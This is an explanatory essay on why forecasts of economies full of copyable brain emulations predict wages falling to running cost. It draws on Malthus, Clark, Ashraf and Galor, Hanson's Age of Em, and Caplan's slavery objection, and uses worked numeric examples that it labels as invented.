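# The Malthusian default: why forecasts of digital societies assume competition down to subsistence wages

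## Malthus's model and the idea of workers who can be copied

A digital worker is a software mind that can replace a human in a job. Several economists and futurists have tried to work out what a society with very many such workers would look like. The most detailed attempt is *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson. These forecasts usually assume that digital workers are cheap to copy, that many of them compete for work, and that no authority can limit their number everywhere. They usually conclude that wages would fall to the cost of keeping a worker running.

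The reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus, an English curate and economist who argued in 1798 that population growth would eventually cancel any gain in living standards. Malthus was answering William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who blamed poverty on bad government. He wanted to show that poverty had a cause that no change of institutions could remove. His contemporary David Ricardo used similar logic to argue that real wages must always return to subsistence, a claim that later writers named the Iron Law of Wages.

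### The model

Gregory Clark builds the simplest version of Malthus's model in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* from three assumptions. People have more children and die at lower rates when they are better off, and they become poorer, on average, as their number grows.

Clark defines subsistence income as the income at which births equal deaths. When income is above that level, the population grows and pushes income down, and when income is below it, the population shrinks and income recovers. A society therefore ends up at subsistence income wherever it starts, which economists call a Malthusian equilibrium.

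Before 1800, land was the reason to assume that more people would mean poorer people. It was a fixed factor, meaning an input whose supply cannot grow with the population. Clark gives the example of a farmer with fifty acres. Working alone, he does best to let cattle or sheep fend for themselves. With a second worker he can keep milk cows, with more he can plough and sow grain, and with still more he can grow vegetables. Total output rises each time, but each new worker adds less than the one before. The extra output from one more worker is called the marginal product, and in a competitive market it equals the wage, so wages fall as the number of workers grows.

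Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, put the same idea into a few lines of algebra. Output depends on technology A, land X and the number of workers L:

Y = (AX)^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much land matters. Income per worker is then y = (AX/L)^α, which falls as L rises. Each adult spends a fixed share γ of income on children, and each child costs ρ to raise, so an adult raises γy/ρ children. Every child in the model has a single parent, so the population holds steady when that number is exactly one. This happens at

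y = ρ/γ

Long-run income does not depend on technology or land. If A doubles, income rises at first, better-off parents raise more children, and the population grows until it too has doubled and income is back where it began. According to Clark, technology before 1800 had this effect, increasing population rather than wealth.

What does appear in the formula is the cost of a child. If children become cheaper to raise, long-run income falls in proportion.

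Clark draws some odd conclusions from this model. War, dirt and disease raise the living standards of the survivors, because they raise the death rate at any given income. If a king takes a tenth of everyone's income and wastes it on palaces, the average subject is no worse off in the long run, because the population shrinks until after-tax income returns to subsistence. Limits on births, however, raise incomes for as long as they last. Malthus was therefore too sweeping about institutions even on his own terms, because a rule that changes how fast people multiply also changes their living standards.

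### The record before 1800

Testing the model against history is difficult because better technology may increase population, but larger populations may also invent more. Ashraf and Galor addressed this by using the date at which each region took up farming. Regions that farmed early were still ahead in technology thousands of years later. The date depended partly on how many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication lived nearby, and Ashraf and Galor argue that this did not affect population in the Common Era in any other way.

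Income estimates for the year 1500 exist for only 31 countries. Among these, a country with 1 per cent more years of farming behind it had 1.34 per cent more people per square kilometre. Its income per head was 0.16 per cent higher, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Similarly, a country with 1 per cent more productive soil had 0.58 per cent more people per square kilometre and 0.04 per cent more income per head. Only the population density data, which covered 96 countries, were sufficient to isolate the causal effect of early farming by using the number of domesticable species. With this method, the estimated effect of 1 per cent more years of farming on population density rose to 2.08 per cent.

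The sample has only thirty-one countries, and the margin of error on the estimated income effect allows for an effect of roughly 0.4 per cent, so "small" is a safer reading than "nil". The income data come from the economic historian Angus Maddison and involve a good deal of guesswork. If Maddison had filled the gaps by assuming that Malthus was right, the test would be circular. Clark makes the opposite complaint, that Maddison assumed technology must have made people richer. Ashraf and Galor reweighted the data in two ways, one of which biases the test against Malthus, and the income effects stayed small.

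They also addressed a rival explanation, that people might have moved to productive regions until wages evened out. This would give dense populations and equal incomes without any Malthusian change in births or deaths. But in that case progress in any region should have raised incomes everywhere, and they found no general rise in incomes between the years 1 and 1000. I see no obvious flaws in this reasoning, though it relies on income figures for just 26 countries.

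Wages also fell towards subsistence very slowly. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated a Malthusian model for England from 1250 to 1870. They found that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague killed many workers and raised the survivors' wages, wages took 116 years to fall halfway back if the number of days people worked varied over time, and 354 years if it did not. Wages could therefore stay well above subsistence for centuries. Steady technical progress could even keep them there, because in this model faster productivity growth raises the level at which wages settle. That level is higher when population responds weakly to income, as it did in humans.

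### How industrial societies escaped

Over the past two centuries, income per head has risen about tenfold, by Ashraf and Galor's figure, and world population has grown about eightfold, according to Federico and Tena (2023). Total output must therefore have grown roughly eightyfold. People multiplied, as Malthus expected, and did so faster than ever before, but output grew even faster.

Part of the reason is that land came to matter less. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the weight of land in English production (α in the formula above) was 0.54 before 1760 and 0.29 by 1860. Coal-burning steam engines supplied energy that had previously come from fields and forests. Because production depended less on the fixed supply of land, an extra worker no longer depressed wages as much. Productivity also grew faster, at about 5 per cent per decade between 1810 and 1860, compared with 2 per cent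 in the two centuries before.

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, describe an intermediate period in which population growth absorbed only part of the growth in output, followed by a demographic transition in which richer societies began to have fewer children. Galor (2012), in *The Demographic Transition*, compares the proposed causes and attributes the decline to rising demand for human capital (educated and skilled workers), which gave parents reason to raise fewer children and spend more on each.

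In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek describes the change as a shift in the economy's bottleneck from land in the Malthusian age to labour in the industrial age. Machines and factories could multiply quickly but workers could not, so labour became scarce and workers became valuable.

Hanson has long suspected that the escape is temporary. If a taste for large families passes from parents to children, groups that have many children should eventually dominate. He points to the Hutterites, an American religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century. The escape has lasted this long partly because a human generation takes decades, and an economy can grow faster than people can have babies.

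### Copying a mind

In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if workers were quick to make. Nine years in AI research had left him with the impression that designing intelligence from scratch is extremely hard. He imagined that computers become powerful enough to run a human mind before anyone knows how to program one, and that neuroscientists learn how the brain's small units, such as cells or synapses, respond to the signals they receive. They could then take a particular brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the computer will respond as the original person would have.

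Hanson's essay uses the word "upload" for software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. The later term is "emulation", or "em". Nobody has made one. Hanson compares the process to moving a program from one kind of computer to another, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Some people doubt that an emulation would feel anything, but the economic argument does not depend on the answer, because an employer pays for what a worker does.

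An emulation's state is data, so a technician could copy it to a second machine. The two minds would start out identical and diverge as their experiences differed. All the copies descended from one original are called a copy clan.

Clark notes that a woman can bear twelve or more children, and each child needs many years of care and schooling before it can do skilled work. A copy of an experienced contract lawyer, by contrast, would have the lawyer's skills on its first day. The cost of a child in Ashraf and Galor's formula would fall to the price of a computer, and the population of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, provided somebody was willing to pay for it.

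Some things would still slow this process. Hanson acknowledges that workers must learn the details of each job, mostly from co-workers, and that a labour market needs time to absorb newcomers. He also expects that many emulations would not want to copy themselves.

More fundamentally, the analogy has no obvious equivalent of land. Ashraf and Galor say that the Malthusian result requires a population that grows when people are better off and a fixed factor, such as land, that makes extra workers less and less productive. Copying workers allows an extreme form of this population growth but doesn't provide a fixed factor. Factories can make more computers, whereas the amount of land in medieval England was fixed. Energy or raw materials might take the place of land, but that needs a separate argument.

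### What "subsistence" means

Clark uses "subsistence income" to mean the income at which a population just replaces itself. This can be far more than people need for bare survival, which is what subsistence means in ordinary speech. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so by Clark's definition incomes were at subsistence both times. Yet an unskilled farm labourer earned the equivalent of eighteen pounds of wheat a day in 1400 and nine pounds in 1650, when two pounds would have kept him fit for work.

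From here on, a digital worker's "subsistence wage" means the full cost of the hardware, energy and upkeep it needs to keep working. Hanson defines the subsistence limit as the point where any further cut in an emulation's standard of living would damage its work so much that it could no longer earn even the lower standard. The subsistence wage therefore includes the cost of whatever rest and comfort a mind needs to work well.

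The lowest pay a mind will accept is separate from the cost of running it. An emulation that could run on very little might still refuse to make copies that would have to live on so little. Hanson calls this a values limit, and if it applies, wages stop falling before they reach running cost. He expects the limit to give way over time, since the emulations most willing to work for low pay would also be the ones that multiply.

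A subsistence wage would cover the cost of running an emulation, but it doesn't directly tell us how pleasant the emulation's life would be. Computing may become very cheap. By one of Hanson's estimates, which assumes molecular-scale computers that do not exist, a brain model running about 260 times faster than a human brain would draw about 16 watts. Billions of small, fast emulations could easily fit in a single high-rise if it had enough power and cooling. A worker earning only subsistence wages could still live in what looks to it like a palace, or any other virtual surroundings it liked, as long as the simulation was affordable.

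An upload's life on low pay could also be wretched, so pay alone doesn't determine welfare. Hanson writes that most uploads would come to "value life even when life is hard or short", and he worries about pirates who steal a copy and torture millions of duplicates into working.

### From the 1994 essay to the economics of AI

The essay already contains most of the later argument, including the remark that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on uploading would only delay the technology. Around 2000, Hanson added machine labour to a standard growth model. *The Age of Em* then developed the emulation scenario at book length, covering topics from firms and cities to mating.

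More recently, economists with no particular interest in emulations have reasoned similarly about AI. Korinek writes output in the coming age as Y = A F(K, L + M), where K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and M is machines, meaning AI computing power and robots. Because M is added to L, a machine can replace a worker in any job, and labour loses the scarcity it has had since the Industrial Revolution.

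Despite the resemblance, Korinek's machines differ from emulations because they are equipment, with owners and running costs but no wages. An emulation is a worker that earns its own pay and has a view on whether its copies should exist. In Korinek's model, the pay that comes under pressure is that of humans, whose food and housing do not get cheaper just because computers do.

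## From free copying to wages at running cost

The argument for subsistence wages among emulations comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Copies are close substitutes for one another, so an employer has no reason to pay one copy more than another would accept.
2. Factories can add the hardware for one more worker at a known cost, and that cost does not climb as the number of workers grows.
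3. Whenever a job pays more than that cost, somebody gains by adding a copy to fill it, and is free to do so.
4. Workers do not restrict their own numbers, either because they do not want to or because they cannot.
5. Output, and with it the demand for labour, does not grow faster than the supply of workers.

Therefore, the wage falls until it just covers the cost of running a worker.

Suppose that running an emulation costs $1,000 a year and that contract lawyers earn $50,000. Copying an emulated lawyer then creates a surplus of up to $49,000, which could go to the new copy, to the original or to whoever paid for the hardware. Each added copy lowers the marginal product of lawyers, and the wage falls with it. But there is still a surplus at $20,000 or $5,000, so people keep adding copies until the wage reaches $1,000, even if nobody wants low wages.

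Emulations multiply because adding one is a good investment, even if nobody wants a family. How fast their population grows therefore depends on finance as well as factories.

The premise about output plays the role that land played in Malthus's model. If every new lawyer brought in enough new business to keep the wage at $50,000, copying would never lower it. Technical progress could have this effect for a while. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is about human wages in an economy with many AI workers. It gives progress a reasonable chance of holding wages steady, or even raising them, by making labour more productive. In the long run, it predicts, progress will slow down, leaving land and energy as the main constraints because investment cannot create more of them. The formal growth models discussed later treat the same question more exactly.

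### The contract lawyer

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether more minds like hers exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and any unique possessions, such as a painting, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes that she would agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. That might depend on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it started with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

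The copy may not need any money to start with. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its own brain and body and still find life worth living while repaying the loan. The lender might be the original lawyer or an outside investor. Hanson thinks the lender could share the risk, which would make the deal more like a joint investment than a simple loan. Since a copy needs no upbringing, it can start repaying as soon as it finds work.

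Hanson then drops the assumption that she is indifferent. She might enjoy her copies' company, but she would presumably dislike the extra competition for legal work. Given both, she has some lowest expected income at which she would still make copies, and she keeps making them until lawyers' pay drops to that level.

Hanson admits that most emulations might reject this reasoning. His argument requires only a few to accept it, as long as there are too many of them to conspire effectively to keep their wages high. The pay of contract lawyers would then quickly fall to near the lowest wage that any of these few would accept. Many existing lawyers would lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers had risen, and a large fraction of those working would be copies of one person.

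A few emulated workers willing to accept low pay are enough to drive down wages, because copying removes the limit on how much work one person can do. A human lawyer who charges a tenth of the going rate can serve only so many clients, so other lawyers' fees barely change. An emulated lawyer who charges the same can be copied until there are enough copies to serve every client in the market.

The reasoning extends to trades that no emulation has learned yet. If a trade pays more than an emulation's minimum plus the cost of learning it, and loans are available, somebody will make copies to learn it. Hanson expects this even if scanning a brain is very expensive or volunteers are very rare, although it would happen more slowly.

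He also notes limits on how well copies can substitute for other workers. Early emulations would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors should be safe from replacement for longer than programmers. A large family of copies may think too much alike to do well in creative trades. Copies would suit contract law better, since many standardised lawyers can build a shared reputation.

In this case, the wage falls only to what the least demanding competent lawyers will accept, which may still be above running cost. The next section covers whether enough capable people would work for running cost.

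### A formula for the wage

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said more exactly where wages should settle once factories can make emulation hardware quickly and in large numbers. For each type of job:

wage = hardware + (training ÷ number of trained copies) + entry payoff

Hardware is the cost of renting and running a computer big enough for the mind. Training is the cost of preparing one emulation for the job, shared among all its trained copies. The entry payoff is, in Hanson's words, "whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete".

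Suppose that hardware costs $1,000 a year, including power and cooling. Training an emulation for a particular job costs the equivalent of $2 million for every year its copies are in use, and the entry payoff is $100 a year per copy. These figures are invented. Only the number of copies changes between the rows.

| Trained copies per supplier | Hardware | Training per copy | Entry payoff | Yearly wage |
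|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $100 | $21,100 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $200 | $100 | $1,300 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $2 | $100 | $1,102 |

Common jobs pay close to running cost, while a speciality with room for only a hundred workers pays about twenty times as much. Nearly all of the difference goes to whoever financed the specialists' training, so the specialists themselves are not rich.

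The hardware cost depends partly on how much a worker rests. An emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen occupies its computer for three hours per hour of work. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware for the same work, and Hanson told io9 that this saving is large enough that most workers would be such copies. Speed matters less, because a mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice the hardware but also does about twice the work.

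The entry payoff is the weakest part of the formula. Suppose one clan has already trained for a job and a second clan considers spending $2 million a year to match it. Once both have trained, each would rather accept $1,001 than leave its copies idle, so competition could push the wage down to about $1,000 and neither would recover its training costs. If the second clan foresees this, it won't train, and the first can charge nearly as much as the job is worth to employers. In 1994 Hanson had already compared training emulations to producing software, where sellers often charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover a large initial outlay. He suggested that some copy families might decide centrally how many copies to make to control prices. The formula can account for this problem through the entry payoff, but it doesn't determine how large that payoff has to be.

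Even a clan with no rival faces at least one limit on what it can charge. In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) predicted that some emulations would let anyone copy them and would do almost any job for whoever paid for their hardware. Other workers could then charge extra only for what they added beyond these freely available minds. In the middle row of the table, an employer with 10,000 vacancies could train one such mind and fill every post with copies of it for $1,200 a head. The clan could not charge much more than that unless its members were better at the work.

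In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and supporting utilities once 1,000 humans have been scanned to make emulations that compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available. A review of *The Age of Em* (2016) on the website Bayesian Investor asked whether wages would be 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence, and took Hanson to be hinting at 50 per cent. An unsigned commenter, apparently Hanson, admitted beneath the review that the book should have been clearer and guessed that 10 per cent is typical.

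With hardware at $1,000, these figures run from $1,010 to $4,000. None of these wages would cover a human's food and housing. An emulation paid $1,010 would have almost nothing left after hardware, while one paid $4,000 could spend three quarters of its pay on other things if it had no training debts. There is good reason to distrust the phrase "near subsistence", because it covers both cases.

### Why talent would stop paying

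Very good lawyers earn more than average ones partly because there are few of them. If emulations can be copied freely, that scarcity disappears. The best lawyer needs no more hardware than a mediocre one, so employers will choose the best, and she can be copied to fill every job. In a passage of his book quoted in a review on the economics website Econlib, Hanson concludes that most of the extra pay people now receive for being smarter, healthier or prettier should vanish, while wages would still vary to cover the cost of training for particular tasks.

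Talent decides who gets copied but has little effect on what each copy earns. Suppose the best lawyer does twice as much work as an average one. Today she might earn twice as much. As an emulation, she competes with thousands of equally good copies of herself, and her wage falls to, say, the $1,300 in the table. The average lawyer, who does half the work, is then worth only $650 to an employer, which is less than his hardware costs, so he gets no job.

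Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Employers would also hire a different mix of workers. They now economise on lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors. The passage quoted by Econlib predicts that they would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors if both cost about the same to employ.

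This reasoning is strongest where several clans are about equally good at a job. If one clan is much better than all the others, it can still charge some talent premium for its lead over the next-best clan, as long as its members do not undercut each other.

Equal wages are also compatible with very unequal wealth, because competition among workers evens out hourly pay but not the ownership of hardware, land and shares. Hanson told io9 that supply and demand explain the price of trades, not who owns what. In an earlier exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), he said that his scenario was consistent with capital in few hands or in many, and even with high or low wage inequality among emulations. By 2016 he was predicting that individual wages would become more equal.

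In his 2012 talk, Hanson predicted that wealth would become more concentrated. A rich human eventually dies, and the heirs usually lack the same gift for making money, whereas an emulation could keep accumulating wealth indefinitely. By his figures, the richest person at the time owned about 0.02 per cent of the world's wealth, and he projected that the richest in an emulation economy would own 3 per cent. The projection relies on an analogy with firms, cities and nations, which also have no fixed lifespan and vary enormously in size. It seems a reasonable guess about the direction of change, but I wouldn't put much weight on the number.

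An audience member asked whether wages could fall while the economy grew quickly. Hanson answered that the number of workers would rise much faster than wages fell. If wages dropped to a fiftieth of their former level while the workforce grew a thousandfold, total wages would be twenty times larger.

### What the employer pays and what the worker keeps

All the wages so far have been gross, meaning what an employer pays for a digital worker's labour. Net pay is what the worker keeps after hardware rent and debt. In the middle row of the table, the gross wage is $1,300, of which the computer's owner receives $1,000, whoever financed the training receives $200, and the copy or its clan keeps at most $100.

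This distinction helps reconcile two forecasts that appear to conflict. Hanson expects the share of world income that goes to wages to rise in an emulation economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, models an economy where computers can do all valuable work, and finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero while computing power's share approaches one. Hanson and Restrepo count income differently. An emulation's gross wage is labour income, even if most of it goes straight to the owner of a computer. If that computer instead runs an AI system that earns no wage, the same money counts as income from computing power.

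Gross wages and net pay can also diverge. Suppose that minds can be copied instantly, but factories need years to build enough computers to run them. Only a million suitable computers exist, each costing $1,000 a year to build and run. With so few workers, each one's labour is worth $50,000 a year. Employers pay that much, so the gross wage is fifty times the annual cost of the computer.

But far more than a million copies would like to run, and a copy without a computer earns nothing. One offers the owner of a computer $10,000 a year, another offers $30,000, and the bidding continues until rent takes all of a copy's wage except the least it will accept. A copy that owns nothing is therefore left with only subsistence from the start, while up to $49,000 a year goes to the owner of its computer. When factories have built enough computers to meet demand, the gross wage and the rent fall together,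 and the copy keeps about as much as before.

Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, treats the price of AI labour as depending on whether demand or supply grows faster. Demand grows as people find new uses for it, and supply grows as factories make more chips and robots. A thought experiment in the post's comments has a witch destroy nearly all the world's chips and allow only one new chip per day. The price of computing would then rise to the value of the best use anyone could find for it. Anyone who expects AI labour to be cheap therefore has to argue that supply will grow faster than demand.

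In Restrepo's model, a human whose work has been fully automated earns the value of the computing power needed to replace him. He keeps this income because his brain does not run on a computer. An emulation that did the same work with the same amount of computing power would earn just as much but spend all of it renting that computing power.

Neither Byrnes nor Restrepo makes this claim about emulations, so it is an inference from their reasoning, and there are several ways it could fail:

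- There might be fewer willing and qualified copies than computers. This seems unlikely to last, because one trained mind can supply any number of copies if nobody prevents it.
- A clan with no close rival might bid as a single unit, rent its hardware cheaply and keep the difference.
- Copies might have signed long leases before rents rose, or the law might let them stay on their computers at a fixed rent.
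- A copy might own its computer, in which case it would collect the scarcity rent itself and could become rich.

Outside these cases the inference looks sound to me. A high gross wage would then be poor evidence that workers are doing well, and a shortage of hardware would delay the fall in gross wages without protecting workers who own nothing. "Running cost" also needs some care, because when hardware is scarce, the rent that keeps a worker running may be far above the cost of building and operating its computer. The wage formula applies later, once the two have converged.

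Debt can have the same effect as rent. Hanson said in 2012 that most of his predictions hold whether a new copy receives its resources as a gift or borrows them and "goes away" if it cannot repay. That may well be true of the gross wage, but starting in debt clearly makes a great difference to the copy.

### Which premises are technical and which are political

Whether copies can substitute for one another is mainly a technical matter of how well emulation works and how much jobs differ. The cost of adding hardware also depends mainly on technology, although a government could raise it by refusing permission for data centres or power stations. Whether output outgrows the supply of workers depends on productivity, investment and natural resources, which policy can influence but not fully control.

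Free entry is partly political, because someone must have the legal right to take the opportunity for profit that a wage above running cost creates. For example, Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse loans to any copy whose fellow copies had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to a whole copy family at once, and he notes that the law would have to allow such arrangements. A state could also tax or forbid copying.

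Whether workers restrict their numbers is political in a wider sense, because it depends on whether they can organise and on what happens to those who don't comply. In the debate with Hughes, Hanson argued that emulations could earn far more than the cost of creating them only if something prevented the vast majority of them from existing. Marcelo Rinesi, another participant, found the forecast of fierce competition reasonable if the world were "devoid of legal, societal or other restrictions", but noted that changing this condition would change the result. Hanson agreed, and said that economic theorists usually start with the simplest model, which tends to have little regulation, and then vary it to see what different policies would do.

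## Whether enough workers would accept the lowest wage

Competition among copies lowers the wage only to the lowest amount that some capable worker will accept. Suppose that running an emulation costs $1,000 a year. Most capable lawyers would refuse to make copies of themselves for less than $30,000 a year, but one would do it for $5,000 and another for $1,200. Copies of the last lawyer would then fill the profession, and the wage would settle at about $1,200.

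In Hanson's 1994 essay, the values limit is the lowest pay at which any capable mind still finds copies worth making. Here that limit is $1,200, and the subsistence limit is $1,000. The gap is small because the values limit depends on the least demanding capable person, not the average person.

Hanson concedes that few people today who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence wages. He also concedes that typical values would stop the population explosion if they lasted, but he doesn't expect them to last.

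### How selection would lower the limit

As wages fall, most emulations stop making copies of themselves. Those that value life even when it is hard keep copying, and their copies share that attitude. If one emulation in a million is willing to continue, and the willing group doubles with each round of copying while the number of others stays the same, the willing make up about half the population after twenty rounds.

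Hanson expects lenders to speed this up by seeking out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because those people's copies are the most likely to repay their loans. The wages in question are per unit of output, according to a footnote. A lawyer who asks for twice the pay but does three times the work costs less per unit of work, so selection doesn't simply favour whoever asks for least.

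Hanson cites *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Ingemar Hansson and Stuart, 1990) for the general principle. In its model, natural selection acts on people's preferences, and the population responds to how people live. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People also save at the golden-rule rate, which gives every generation the highest consumption that can last, and they behave as if the well-being of distant descendants counted as much as their own.

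Hansson and Stuart find that work, saving, consumption and population density all vary with the environment, so not everyone ends up as poor as possible. The economist Jason Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving*, a summary of their paper, that a harsh environment selects for people who work and save more, and leaves a sparse population with a lot of capital per head.

Collins also notes that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires, while savings rates in Asian countries come closer. So human preferences don't fit the prediction very well. Hanson's explanation is that human surroundings have changed too quickly in recent centuries for selection to keep up. That may be right, but then the best evidence for the theorem would have to come from a population that multiplies much faster than humans.

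### Whether copies meet the conditions

This kind of selection works only if descendants inherit their ancestors' values, values vary, and there are enough rounds of reproduction for small differences to add up.

Emulations would easily meet the inheritance requirement. A copy begins with all of the original's values, whereas a human child picks up many of its values from friends, schools and books. Hanson argues that ideas from outside the family would therefore interfere much less. An employer could probably also keep restarting a worker from a recording made on a day when it was keen to work, so that its enthusiasm never had time to fade.

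There would also be many rounds of copying, at least while factories can supply hardware, and Hanson argues that selection could then once again keep up with a changing world.

Variation is the doubtful requirement, because faithful copying limits it. This hardly matters at first, since billions of humans already differ in what they would put up with, and selection can favor the extreme cases among those who are capable and willing to be scanned. Once their copies dominate, further change needs new differences. Hanson says values could then change only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Members of a copy clan might try hard to differ from one another, and experimenters could use drugs or even torture, rerunning each trial from an identical starting point. He does not advocate such experiments, and he suspects that ordinary human values are flexible enough to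 make them unnecessary.

Selection could therefore quickly bring wages down to the lowest wage any capable volunteer would accept. Nobody has measured how far that wage is above the cost of running a copy, so it is unclear whether selection could bring wages all the way down to that cost. Nobody has surveyed highly skilled people about what a copy's life would have to be like for them to agree to make one.

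There is some indirect evidence that enough workers would accept subsistence wages. Hanson points out in *The Age of Em* that almost all humans lived on near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago and that a billion still do (quoted in Caplan 2016). These people generally still had children, so subsistence income doesn't stop people from reproducing. But few of them had much better options, while a successful lawyer deciding whether to make a copy can decline. The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes Hanson's passage to attack it, remarks that a middle-class American parent would find no comfort in hearing that a child was destined for the usual fate of animals and peasants.

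The same book gives a better reason to expect volunteers. Poor emulations need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or exhaustion, and they could have excellent entertainment in their free time. A high-earning professional might accept that life even if they would refuse a peasant's. If so, the values limit may be close to running cost even before selection has had much effect.

### What selection would preserve

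Hanson expects selection among emulations to favour whatever values give a line of copies the highest long-term return on its investments, including investments in skills and leisure, because money buys new copies. He therefore doesn't predict that emulations will become as poor as they can be. Minds too reluctant to copy themselves end up with a shrinking share of the wealth, while those that copy themselves wildly because they like company become more numerous for a while but then lose out too.

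The point about wild copying follows from how returns compound. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, describes a result by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley on which investors survive when reproduction is asexual. Selection favours those who are as patient as possible and who value wealth logarithmically, so each doubling is worth as much to them as the last.

Suppose a venture triples the money put into it half the time and loses all of it otherwise. A line of copies that stakes everything each round multiplies its wealth by 1.5 on average, but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds. A line that stakes a quarter of its wealth each round multiplies that wealth by 1.5 when it wins and by 0.75 when it loses. It grows by 12.5 per cent over one win and one loss, or about 6 per cent a round, and never goes broke. An investor with logarithmic values would stake exactly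 a quarter.

A family that invests like this keeps reserves and may be quite rich, but it has no reason to spend the money on its members' comfort unless comfort makes them work better. Rest, friendship and a pleasant view would survive to the extent that they raise productivity enough to cover their cost. In Hanson's account, "frills" that add less to long-term productivity than they cost would disappear.

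He expects attitudes to death to change in the same way. Some ventures would give a copy a small chance of making a large profit and a large chance of running out of money and losing its computer. Many people would refuse to make a copy for such a venture. Others might regard the copy's end as no worse than forgetting a party after getting drunk, and selection would favour them. The wish to raise children may be the hardest to remove, since a child is expensive and an adult copy can start work at once.

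Spending on status is harder to classify as a frill. In an online exchange about the long-run standard of living, the cryptographer Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that people buy expensive televisions partly to attract mates and gain social standing, so selection might preserve such spending. Hanson answered that he expected a subsistence lifestyle to include some signalling, but not for signalling to take up 99 per cent of spending. Wei Dai then asked how sure he was that it would not take up more than half.

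If running costs were $1,000, a worker who spent half of its income on status would need $2,000, which is still within the factor of four that Hanson allows between wages and hardware costs. A worker who spent 99 per cent on status would need $100,000, and the forecast would be badly wrong. Hanson's reply accepts that workers would spend some of their income on status but disputes how much, and it gives no reason why the share should be small.

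Copying gives emulations some reason to spend less on status and accept lower wages. An emulation can multiply without a mate, though it needs a lender and an employer. If they have already dealt with 10,000 copies of the same mind, they learn little about its ability from an expensive office. Prestige could still help one clan of copies win contracts from an equally good rival, and then neither could safely stop paying for it. That spending would raise wages above bare upkeep, though it might not make anyone's life more pleasant.

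### Caplan's objection: docile slaves

The discussion so far has assumed that workers would have a choice. Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, doubts this. In his first critique of *The Age of Em*, he asked why anyone would copy ordinary ambitious people when they could copy the most "robot-like" ones, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. If owners did that, he argued, emulations would resemble purpose-built AI far more than Hanson allows.

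Caplan (2016) later argued that most humans would not regard emulations as human, and that the law would not either. Humans would choose, out of self-interest, which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, and slavery would be an option. In his view, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know how much the worker can do, and copying removes that uncertainty. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieve, and then threaten every later copy with pain if it falls short. Caplan calls this a great outcome because he thinks emulations would not be conscious.

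If Caplan is right, it doesn't matter whether workers' values would let them accept the lowest wage, because owners make the copies without asking them. Owners cover the workers' upkeep and keep the rest of what they earn. As long as many owners compete and can add hardware freely, the price of labour still falls to running cost. His objection is therefore a much bigger problem for Hanson's picture of how emulations would live than for the forecast about wages.

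Because the first scans would destroy the brain, Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first people scanned must either expect their emulations to be treated decently or die against their will. He imagines them as volunteers, high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery.

Hanson's main argument in *The Future of Slavery* is economic. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, which owners have historically combined in several ways.

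| Arrangement | How it works | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner directs the work and threatens pain | Galleys, mines, cotton fields |
| Mixed control | The slave decides many details, keeps some income and rarely suffers pain | Domestic service, complex jobs |
| Debt | The worker owes a fixed sum or a share of income, and otherwise chooses job and home | Slaves in cities of the American South |
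| Ransom | The slave or the slave's associates buy the rights back | Often turned into a debt |

Full control suits simple tasks that an overseer can check. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex work, where motivation and the risk of sabotage matter more, so he thinks an investor would earn about as much from a debt as from ownership. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea supports the general pattern in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984). In his model, supervision and pain are effective for work that mainly takes effort, while ordinary rewards do better for work that takes care. He uses the model to explain how owners governed their slaves and when they freed them.

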